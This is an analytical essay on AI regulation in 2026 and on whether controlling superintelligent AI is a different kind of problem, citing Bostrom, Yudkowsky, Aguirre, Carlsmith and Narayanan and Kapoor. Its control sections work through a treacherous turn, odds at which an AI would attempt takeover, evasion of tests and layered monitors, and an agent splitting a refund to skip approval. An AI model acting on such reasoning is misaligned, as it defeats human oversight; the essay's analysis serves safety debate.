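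Gates wants compulsory monitoring of any model that can design new molecules, since it might also be able to design a new disease. The rule would cover free models and would have to prevent companies from copying a model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. It would be hard to enforce once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, so it would have to apply before publication. He also proposes national bodies that can set priorities across government departments, and an international organisation that draws on nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the treaties that protect the ozone layer.

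In September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. This resembles Amodei's plan, except that it is not compulsory. Companies have no common testing method, and the government appoints no auditor.

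The European Union has binding rules, but it has postponed many of them. Its AI Act requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, The National Law Review reported that month. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but by August 2028 the Act will be four years old and the systems it regulates will have changed a great deal. The high-risk duties also depend mainly on a system's use rather than its capability. Separate rules require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, with the same threshold of 10²⁵ operations as Anthropic's proposal.

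Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think inspection isn't enough. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote in reply to Amodei's November plan, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough*. Their bill, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists.

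The argument for a ban is that inspectors may be unable to judge a system much more capable than they are. But a ban also needs inspectors, to decide when a system has reached the threshold for superintelligence. That threshold is becoming less clear, since an executive order issued with the accord directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. Amodei rejects even a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A ban in one country wouldn't prevent that, but a treaty with working inspections might.

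| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois | Passed | Yes, as each takes effect |
| EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | In force | Yes |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Passed, then postponed | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Federal testing under the June executive order | In operation | No |
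| White House Accord | Signed | No |
| Amodei's federal testing rules, with power to block | Proposal | No |
| Evaluators inside companies | Voluntary at some companies | No |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bill in Congress | No |
| Token tax and "Human Reserved" jobs | Proposals | No |
| Wage insurance, retention credits, basic income or capital accounts for AI displacement | Proposals | No |

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation the Democrats passed, and that Congress was unlikely to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought that Republicans might cooperate on safety after seeing the consequences of inaction.

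### Objections to the testing plan

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is when a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Large companies can benefit from expensive rules because their smaller rivals can't afford them. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 4% for one with $500 million. But the June thresholds exempt most small developers, so this version of the objection is fairly weak. Anthropic also makes two requests that a company seeking lenient rules would be unlikely to make. It asks Congress not to override state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strict as Anthropic's strongest proposals, and not to shield compliant companies from lawsuits.

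Industry is more likely to capture regulators through expertise, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them have worked for the developers or hope to. Anthropic suggests disclosure of financial interests, waiting periods before evaluators change jobs, and a common industry fund to pay evaluators. These precautions are sensible, but they won't create more experts. Industry can also prevent regulation, and if the reports about the May order are right, Sacks helped it do so.

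Another objection is that the government may be less trustworthy than the companies. An official who can block a model can use that power to punish a company that criticises the president, or to favour one that cooperates with the military. Anthropic's framework therefore includes options that would require the agency to go to court before imposing a penalty, hold equally capable models to the same standard, and act only on a fixed list of violations.

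These protections have drawbacks. If the agency can't act on its own assessment of risk, it can't intervene when a qualified evaluator with full access makes an honest mistake. Courts are also slow, although the framework would allow temporary orders in an emergency. Careful drafting can't remove the conflict between these protections and quick action, because a government could use any power to act quickly against a dangerous model to act just as quickly against an unpopular company.

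Companies may also comply with the rules without doing much to reduce risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, because new laws increasingly rely on policies that the companies write themselves. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer would certify each year that it had followed its own framework, and a company whose framework required little could do so truthfully.

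Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports compulsory risk reports but doesn't know how to specify them so that Meta or Elon Musk's xAI would find them hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate safety policy. He also worries about testing because the major developers already test their models before release but aren't obliged to act on a bad result.

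Amodei's power to block would create that obligation, but only if the evaluators learn what the company knows. An evaluator inside the company can compare a report with what the engineers do, and Mowshowitz sees this as a partial answer to gaming. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such access. He says evaluators have so far had less access than employees, because the companies also have trade secrets to protect.

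## The case that control becomes a different problem near superintelligence

Giving evaluators full access to a company helps only if they can understand what they find. Several writers on AI doubt that anyone could understand a superintelligent system, and they give other reasons why the methods used to control today's systems would fail on it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, quotes him asking how a project's sponsor can ensure that it produces a superintelligence "that would realize the sponsor's goals". Bostrom hoped for a solution but thought developers would need one before the first superintelligence existed.

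Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much more pessimistic in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into a Before, when AI systems can't kill everyone or resist people who want to change their goals, and an After, when a superintelligence "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed" (quoted by a reader in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Developers have to use the Before period to work out methods that will still work in the After period.

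In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, argues that people would lose meaningful control over a superintelligence even if its aims were perfectly good, because it would think too fast and too deeply for them to direct it. He defines meaningful control as five abilities: to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He concludes that the first company to build a superintelligence would not keep control of the system's power for long. Earlier that year, in *Keep the Future Human*, he had urged people not to build superintelligence.

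Together, these writers rely on five mechanisms. Each depends on a separate assumption, and some would make control harder without making it a different problem.

### Overseers can no longer judge the work

Suppose an AI system proposes a plan with a serious flaw, and each human reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing it, independently of the others. Nine reviewers will catch the flaw about 96% of the time. If the plan is so difficult that each reviewer has only a 1% chance, nine will catch it about 9% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 300 reviewers. If no reviewer can recognise the flaw, adding more won't help.

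The last case is a difference in kind, and it depends on the assumption that checking work takes nearly as much ability as doing it. That assumption is often false. People who cannot solve a sudoku can still check a finished one, and a small program can check every step of a formal mathematical proof that no human could have found. But nobody has a program that can check a plan to reform a country's pensions, and the plan's flaws might take thirty years to appear. This case is therefore a much bigger threat to control over policy, strategy and long research programmes than to control over mathematics.

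Whether control becomes a different problem also depends on the size of the capability gap. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) calls superintelligence a fundamentally different problem from ordinary robot ethics, because such a system could use many kinds of resources to pursue objectives that people might not understand. Writers often illustrate the gap by comparing humans with ants. Conitzer reverses the comparison by imagining humans who have to serve ants, and suggests that people working on current alignment methods may have a much smaller gap in mind. An ant can't tell whether a human is serving it well, but when the gap is smaller, the weaker party may be able to detect some failures. For example, a ten-year-old with a dishonest guardian would miss most of the fraud but might notice that the money had run out.

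A related argument is that nobody can control a mind they don't understand. Rudnick cites the historian of technology George Dyson, who thinks any system simple enough to understand will be too simple to behave intelligently. If he is right, people can't understand any intelligent system, including those well short of superintelligence. Employers get by without understanding their employees' brains because they can judge the work and have a fair idea of what people want.

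### Good behaviour stops being evidence

In Bostrom's "treacherous turn", an AI system has different aims from its developers and understands that they would retrain it or switch it off if they found out. While it is weak, behaving well is the best way to achieve its aims. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it no longer has this reason to behave well, and its behaviour changes without warning. Until then, the developers see a system that behaves better as it gets smarter, just as they would if it were aligned.

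Some arithmetic shows how much this weakens a test. Suppose developers think it equally likely that a new system is aligned or misaligned. An aligned system passes every test, and a misaligned one fails each test with probability *f*. After *n* clean tests,

probability that the system is aligned = 1 ÷ (1 + (1 − *f*)ⁿ)

If a misaligned system has a 20% chance of failing each test, it has only about a 1% chance of passing 20 tests, so 20 clean results raise the developers' confidence that the system is aligned from 50% to about 99%. If a misaligned system is careful and has only a 1% chance of failing each test, it has an 82% chance of passing all 20, and the same results raise their confidence only to about 55%. They would need more than 450 clean tests to reach 99%.

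Even this is generous to the developers, because it treats each test as an independent chance to detect misalignment. A system that recognises one test as a test can probably recognise the next. Suppose instead that the system has a 50% chance of being aligned, a 25% chance of being misaligned and clumsy, failing a fifth of its tests, and a 25% chance of being misaligned and careful enough never to fail. Twenty clean tests raise the developers' confidence that it is aligned to 66%. A million more would leave it just below 67%, because the first twenty have nearly ruled out a clumsy system and no number of tests can rule out a careful one. A misaligned system that passes them all is almost certainly of the careful, more dangerous kind.

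A system would behave like this only if it had aims that reach beyond its present task, since otherwise it would have nothing to wait for. Those aims would also have to conflict with what people want, and the system would have to know enough about its situation to tell a test from a real opportunity. Intelligence alone does not guarantee any of these conditions, although Yudkowsky and Soares think that almost any long-term aim would conflict with what people want. *Contra Collier on IABIED* summarises their argument that a system with such an aim would find it useful to survive, acquire resources and remove threats, including people, who could switch it off.

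Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to choosing a dictator. Before putting your colleague Bob in charge of the country, you could make him mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses his position. But the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away, so you learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army.

In the same discussion, a critic replies that AI systems will do the work of an intern, then of a manager, and perhaps later of a mayor and a governor, rather than jump from the town to the country. To reach the top unsuspected, they would have to hide their intentions perfectly at every stage while still making mistakes at everything else. This seems to me the best answer to the treacherous turn as Bostrom described it, but it works less well against a system that has no hostile plan to hide. Such a system might never consider taking power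 until it could succeed, and developers would then have nothing to detect before that point.

A system that waits for better odds of a successful takeover may be replaced first. Suppose that, by its own aims, it would value a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued good behaviour at 40. It gains by trying once its chance of success exceeds 40%. If the developers are about to replace it, good behaviour may be worth only 5, and it gains by trying at anything above 5%. Attempts with such poor odds would mostly fail where people could see them. Developers who replace their models every few months may therefore get a warning that is missing from Bostrom's story, but it will help only if they recognise it and don't just train the next model until it stops showing the behaviour.

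### A serious failure can't be undone

Engineers make most things safe by letting them fail and fixing what went wrong. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that this stops working for superintelligence because people wouldn't survive the first serious failure. He takes his examples from spaceflight, where engineers can't reach a broken machine to repair it.

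In November 1982, NASA engineers sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander, which had been on Mars for six years, to help its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another instruction. The engineers had made the software changeable from Earth so that they could correct errors, but this error removed their means of correcting it. Developers would be in the same position if a faulty AI system resisted retraining or disabled its off switch. An off switch therefore reduces the risk but does not guarantee that they could correct the system.

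The Mars Observer, launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million, illustrates the limits of testing. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and could test parts in vacuum chambers, but it couldn't reproduce those eleven months on the ground. Yudkowsky thinks that going from testing weak AI systems to relying on a superintelligence is a far bigger step than going from ground tests to spaceflight, and that developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its valves. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly describes the book as arguing that AI is a harder problem than even the hardest space missions.

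This mechanism requires a point after which failure is final. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to make this idea precise in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He ties it to a "decisive strategic advantage", which means roughly that AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. The first critical try is the first moment at which they have that advantage. He distinguishes several kinds of advantage, so it doesn't have to belong to one system acting alone.

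Carlsmith adds that people can learn from failures short of that point, for example if they catch AI systems attempting to take over. He also points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, usually by practising in less dangerous conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, Viking 1, also succeeded, and the lander worked for six years.

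Yudkowsky argues that people can learn something from weaker systems, but not enough, because the safe experiments differ from the real situation in the respect that matters most. You can't find out whether someone will be honest with a billion dollars by lending them ten. Some readers replied to *Irretrievability* that how much carries over from weak systems to strong ones is still a quantitative question, and that historical analogies can't answer it. I think they are right. The argument shows that failure would be disastrous, which is a reason to demand far better evidence than usual before going ahead. It doesn't show that the problem is hard, since a problem that allows only one attempt can still be easy.

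AI could also cause irreversible harm while obeying people. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) worries less about a disobedient superintelligence than about an obedient one that helps a doomsday cult design a virus. He accepts that people have usually allowed new technology and dealt with problems as they arose, and that this has worked for thousands of inventions. But this approach works only if institutions have time to adapt, and experts can be badly wrong about how much time there is. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

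### The system works too fast

Aguirre explains the effect of speed with the story of a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of her company's pace. While she sleeps for eight hours, almost 17 days pass at the company. A one-hour meeting takes up two company days, and a year at the company is about a week for her. Each company day lasts 29 minutes for her, so if her staff bring her one decision a day and each takes her an hour to think through, she can settle just under half of them, even if she never sleeps.

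In Aguirre's analogy, as Clark (2025) explains it in *Import AI 435*, the CEO's employees mean well, but they can't run a company that waits for her, so they find ways to route decisions around her. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds this "quite persuasive". This is the part of Aguirre's case that doesn't depend on the system being misaligned, since employees who shared all her goals would have the same reason to stop asking her.

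The figure of fifty is within the range Amodei gives in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects powerful AI to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though he notes that the physical world or other software may slow it down. If bacteria take two days to grow, a faster scientist still waits two days. The chief executive would therefore have more time to supervise a drug trial than a cyberattack.

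She could also keep the important decisions and delegate the rest. The newsletter Understanding AI makes this argument about the military: an AI system may fly a drone from second to second, as a self-driving car steers itself, while generals choose what to attack. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* lists a similar objection, that people already own software far superior to them in some respects and haven't lost power to it. Both points apply well to software with a narrow job. But a general who chooses between three targets depends on whoever drew up the list. If the AI system gathers the intelligence, writes the summary and recommends an option, the general may still formally make the decision but have lost most of the influence over it. The system's speed then becomes harmful because people can't check what it tells them, so they again face the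 problem of judging its work.

Aguirre's analogy also leaves out that people can pause an AI system. A company can't freeze while its chief executive sleeps, but a computer program isn't harmed by waiting a week for approval. The delay could still make its owner lose to a competitor who doesn't wait. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman suggests that companies run by AI might operate much faster than those run by people, and that the same might apply to armies and governments. The speed argument therefore depends on competition as well as speed, and it would be much weaker if a rule slowed every competitor equally.

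### Abler systems find more loopholes

A superintelligence might follow its instructions exactly and still defeat their purpose. Bostrom called this "perverse instantiation". In one of his examples, people give a system the goal of making them smile, and it paralyses their faces into permanent grins. The coding agent that splits a large refund in two to avoid needing a manager's approval is a mild version of the same fault.

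The danger grows with capability because a more capable system considers more options. Suppose one plan in a million satisfies the instructions through a harmful loophole and scores higher than any plan that does what was intended. A system that considers a thousand plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one. A system that considers a million has a 63% chance, and one that considers ten million will almost certainly find one. The same instructions may therefore work for years and then fail when a more capable system follows them.

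The system in Bostrom's examples may understand perfectly that nobody wanted the grins, though readers often take it to be stupid, like a genie that mishears a wish. The critic who objected to the Bob comparison says that few researchers still expect AI to misunderstand instructions this way, and today's chatbots do grasp what people mean very well. But a system can understand a wish without caring about it, and Yudkowsky likewise sees the problem as what a superintelligence would prefer. The mechanism therefore assumes that training leaves the system pursuing whatever earned a high score, instead of what the developers meant the score to measure.

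The argument doesn't need a threshold. In the example of the system that considers ten million plans, removing nine out of ten loopholes reduces the risk from near certainty to 63%, and removing 99 out of 100 reduces it to below 10%. Each tenfold increase in the number of plans requires a tenfold reduction in loopholes to keep the risk the same. That standard is demanding, but meeting it is a matter of proportionate effort, unless nobody survives the first loophole the system finds.

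### Whether control is impossible in principle

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further than Bostrom or Yudkowsky and concludes that the control problem has no solution. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he points out that computer scientists normally ask whether a problem can be solved before they work on it for years, and that nobody has shown that the control problem can be. He argues that developers can make AI safer but never 100% safe, and that anything less is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

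He reaches this conclusion for the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable. Some of his reasoning depends on a very strict idea of control. In one proof, a person orders an AI system to disobey. The system disobeys whether it follows the order or ignores it, so complete obedience is impossible. The logic is correct, but it applies equally to any system that can understand the order, however simple, and it doesn't show whether a superintelligence would stop when asked.

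He also presents a dilemma in the version titled *On Controllability of AI*. If an AI system refuses malicious orders, people have lost some control over it, and if it obeys them, it isn't safe. This is true, but people often want to give up that kind of control. A car that refuses to drive into a crowd takes a decision away from its driver, but nearly everyone would prefer it to a car that obeys.

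*Superintelligence cannot be contained* uses the theory of what computers can calculate to argue that no program can always determine correctly whether running another program would harm people. Such a checker would have to judge programs that run a calculation and do something harmful only if it finishes. To judge all of them correctly, it would have to work out whether each calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every possible calculation.

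Turing's theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but developers don't need one. They could run only the programs they can prove safe and refuse all others, including some harmless ones. The theorem doesn't settle whether a useful superintelligence could be among the provable programs. That question is open, though the prospects are poor for anything built like today's models. The theorem also applies equally to ordinary software, such as payroll programs, so it can't show that control becomes a different problem near superintelligence.

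Rudnick tries to prove from definitions alone that humans can't control a superintelligence. His ten-step argument depends on the fifth step, that anything able to limit a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is. Humans are by definition less intelligent, so they can't limit it. Rudnick acknowledges a counterexample to the general rule, a parasitic fungus that makes infected ants climb and bite into a leaf, although it is surely no cleverer than the ant. He responds by restricting the rule to superintelligences, where nobody has yet observed an exception. This avoids the counterexample but gives no reason to believe the premise. Even an object with no intelligence can limit an intelligent being, as a locked door limits a prisoner.

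The weakest step in the argument that control is impossible is the inference that imperfect control would be worthless. Yampolskiy is right that small risks add up. A 1% chance of losing control each year would leave only a 37% chance of keeping it for a century, but a 0.01% chance each year would leave a 99% chance. To show that the problem is hopeless, he would need to show that nobody can reduce the annual risk to 0.01%, and his arguments that control can't be perfect don't address this.

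The argument that control becomes a different kind of problem near superintelligence doesn't depend on control being impossible. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that human science could solve all the difficulties he listed if it had a hundred years and unlimited attempts. Aguirre concedes that developers might in theory reach a controlled superintelligence by building formally verified systems and extending their abilities very gradually, though he thinks this would require companies to reverse almost completely how they work now.

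### Which mechanisms need a threshold

Speed and loopholes don't by themselves create a capability gap beyond which extra effort is useless. People fall further behind as AI gets faster, but they can slow it down. Instructions also fail more often as the AI considers more options, and people can respond by writing better ones. Yampolskiy's own summary, that control decreases as capability increases, also describes a gradual decline.

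A gradual change can still have a sudden effect. One reader of *Irretrievability* proposed describing Yudkowsky's examples in terms of control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots. A controller fails when a system drifts off course faster than the controller can correct it. Suppose overseers can fix ten problems a day. They keep up if nine new problems appear each day, but if eleven appear, they are 365 behind after a year. This small increase turns a stable situation into one that keeps getting worse. Two more overseers would fix it, though, so effort can move this threshold.

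Hiring more reviewers helps catch a flaw in an AI's work as long as each reviewer has some chance of seeing it. When that chance reaches zero, adding reviewers stops helping, and the problem becomes different in kind. Tasks would reach that point at different times, and some might never reach it.

The treacherous turn and irreversibility both depend on the same threshold, the point at which AI systems become able to defeat everyone who might stop them. Past that point, a misaligned system no longer has a reason to behave well, and people can no longer recover if it doesn't. If the system is careful enough to behave well until then, its first real test is one that nobody can repeat. More testing beforehand adds little if the system recognises the tests, and having more people ready to repair the damage afterwards doesn't help. Together, these points are the best argument that control becomes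 a different kind of problem, but the argument is only as strong as the assumption that a system could be both misaligned and that careful.

Critics say there may be no single day on which AI crosses the threshold and becomes able to take over, because it will probably become dangerous in hacking, biology and persuasion at different times. Yudkowsky replies that gradual change doesn't guarantee time to learn. He gives the example of 1940, when the German army crossed into France one battalion after another and the French still had no chance to rebuild the Maginot Line, their chain of border forts, in the right place.

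The threshold may also depend less on superintelligence than the argument usually implies. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose varying degrees of control to AI far below that level, and that losing control over smaller matters needn't mean losing it over larger ones. Carlsmith describes a range of ways people could lose control. At one end, a system escapes from a secure laboratory using only its own abilities, which would take an extremely capable system. At the other, people have already put AI in charge of companies, courts and armies, and it needs to do very little more. How capable a system must be to be dangerous therefore depends on what people have put it in charge of. For example, if a company lets an AI system run the security software meant to monitor it, the system needs less capability to be dangerous.

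## The case that control remains a manageable problem

If the danger of an AI system depends on what people put it in charge of, they can limit the danger by being careful about what they hand over. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base their case for optimism on this idea. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are optimistic because, they argue, developers can look inside a model and change it in ways that nobody can change a person. Dario Amodei thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI.

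These arguments support one another less than their similar conclusions suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor have limited faith in the kind of training that Belrose and Pope rely on, and they oppose the export controls on AI hardware that Amodei supports.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of without scientific breakthroughs or drastic laws, and that it will change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

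Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning how much it can change the world around it. People lose control when capable systems gain power and then use it against human interests. Those who fear superintelligence usually assume that nobody can prevent capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving the systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they want to stop that growth from turning into power. For example, a highly capable trading program can't lose anyone's money if it has no access to an account.

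People who think control will remain manageable have some historical reason to expect that power will be handed over slowly. Electric motors did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A widely sold program for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is little help in finding cases that doctors haven't noticed. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but using it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

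Slow adoption also gives people a chance to find faults while they do little harm. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ran red lights and stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let a similar machine run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations nearly always work this way, giving a system more responsibility only after it has done well with less.

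### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor see a small role for aligning a model and trusting its judgement, and a small role for having a person approve everything it does. Debates about control often consider only these two methods. Approving every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so the person starts approving actions without checking them, or the company loses to a competitor that skips the approvals.

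Narayanan and Kapoor list many methods for controlling AI systems. Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software can alert a person when something unusual happens. A fail-safe puts a broken system into a harmless state, and a circuit breaker halts a system when it crosses a limit. Stock exchanges added circuit breakers after the "flash crash" of 2010. Engineers can give a program only the access its task needs, design its actions so that people can undo them, and use formal verification (a mathematical proof that code meets its specification) for the critical parts. None of these methods requires anyone to know what goal the system is pursuing. In their 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

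Combining several defences can stop almost all harmful actions, but it works much less well against a system that understands those defences. Suppose an audit, a monitor and an access limit each stop 90% of harmful actions, and each fails independently of the others. Only one harmful action in a thousand gets past all three. Now suppose that 2% of harmful actions come from a system that understands all three defences well enough to avoid them. About 2% of harmful actions then get through, some twenty times as many, and adding a fourth defence that the system also understands changes almost nothing. Ordinary safety engineering works so well partly because the hazards it deals with, such as leaking valves, can't learn how the defences work and avoid them.

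Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI won't have such an advantage, because they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. They concede that in chess a person can hardly improve on the machine's moves, but they think few real tasks depend so heavily on fast calculation. Where speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. This answer works only if people have tools they can trust, so it doesn't help if their only capable assistant is the system they are worried about or a close copy of it.

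Narayanan and Kapoor predict that as machines take over more tasks, a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. Factory work has already changed in this way, from making things by hand to programming machines, watching production lines and dealing with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to drive most of the shift toward controlling AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

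Their best evidence for this is self-driving cars. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, leads the industry, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and announced that it would close. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they also describe social media, where competition pushed companies towards feeds that may harm users, and regulators were slow to respond. They attribute the difference partly to how easily people can trace the damage. Car crashes are obvious, but researchers still argue about how recommendation algorithms affect teenagers. The damage from an AI system that quietly misled its supervisors would also be hard to trace, so the market would be a poor defence against the failure that worries pessimists most.

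### Resilience and its price

For the dangers that remain, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to limit the damage from shocks and recover from it. They think defences inside the model can't provide most of the protection, because whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect against phishing without relying on the model, and they would also obstruct an AI system that sent phishing emails on its own initiative.

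They therefore oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who has powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on freely downloadable models. If most of the economy runs on two or three models, a flaw in one affects much of it at once. They acknowledge that open models would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but would make a superintelligence harder to contain if one appeared. They advise promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course. That is reasonable for a subsidy or regulation, which a government can withdraw, but not for the release of a model, because nobody can recall it once thousands of people have downloaded it.

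### Slow adoption is not the same as safety

Critics object that AI could spread slowly and still be unlike any earlier tool. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes this objection at length. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI is gradually leading to systems that can replace people in much of what they do.

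Part of this dispute is about the word "normal." In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compared AI's likely effect on mental work to the industrial revolutions' effect on physical work. His interviewer replied that something on the scale of electricity still felt pretty abnormal.

The more serious part of the objection is that how fast a technology spreads doesn't determine how hard it is to control. Electric motors took decades to change factories, but they never became able to make plans. A country could spend forty years putting AI systems in charge of its banks, courts and power grid, and still end up with systems that nobody can check. It would have had more time to learn than a country that did it in four years, which is a real advantage only if what it learned from the early systems applied to the later ones.

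Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate treatment. They are open about this omission, but it is a large one, because armies hand power to AI directly, face the strongest competition, and can't rely on customers to punish a careless supplier.

Their later *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) limits the argument further by explaining that their views on jobs and on misuse have different foundations. Slow adoption protects jobs, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. Their view on misuse relies instead on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do. The point about attackers also seems to apply to a misaligned system that acts by itself, since it wouldn't need anyone to adopt it properly either. The history of electricity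 is therefore much better evidence about wages than about control.

AI companies are another exception to slow adoption. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. In the essay, progress depends on feedback from the outside world, as companies build products, customers try them and institutions adapt. But a company that uses a new model for its own research can skip most of those stages. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even an AI that improved its own design would face obstacles that better design can't remove, such as the need for real-world data and permission to act. They admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly.

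### Which predictions 2026 has tested

The economic forecast has held up so far. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson noted that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and radiologists, whom many expected AI to replace, were gaining jobs and pay. But this is a mild test, because those who expect an abrupt change mostly expect it after AI has automated its own development.

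The forecast about work has a more mixed record. At the software company that doubled its output with AI, people did more checking in total but reviewed a smaller share of the changes. Narayanan and Kapoor expected bad results to discourage companies from giving up too much control. But the share of changes this company reverted did not rise, so it had no obvious commercial reason to return to reviewing a larger share. Mistakes are usually easiest to reverse in software, so a hospital might behave differently.

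Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions matter more for control, because they concern the capability gap itself. The reasoning is that much of the error in a forecast comes from chance, and no amount of intelligence can remove it. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a lower score is better. If a candidate really has a 60% chance of winning, a perfect forecaster says 60% and can expect a score of

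0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

If a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), and even a superintelligence could improve on that by only 0.01. But suppose the evidence, properly used, shows that the candidate has a 90% chance. A forecaster who sees this can expect a score of 0.09, while one who still says 60% can expect 0.18. The prediction therefore depends on how much of what looks like chance to good forecasters really is chance.

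Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for winning forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they are close to the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from training and tools, including AI, not biology. This is a fair reply, but it makes their prediction harder to test. An AI that beat untrained volunteers wouldn't refute it, and the human teams may use better software each year. A proper test of persuasion also needs real stakes. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised an experiment that measured whether AI could get people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often do that willingly.

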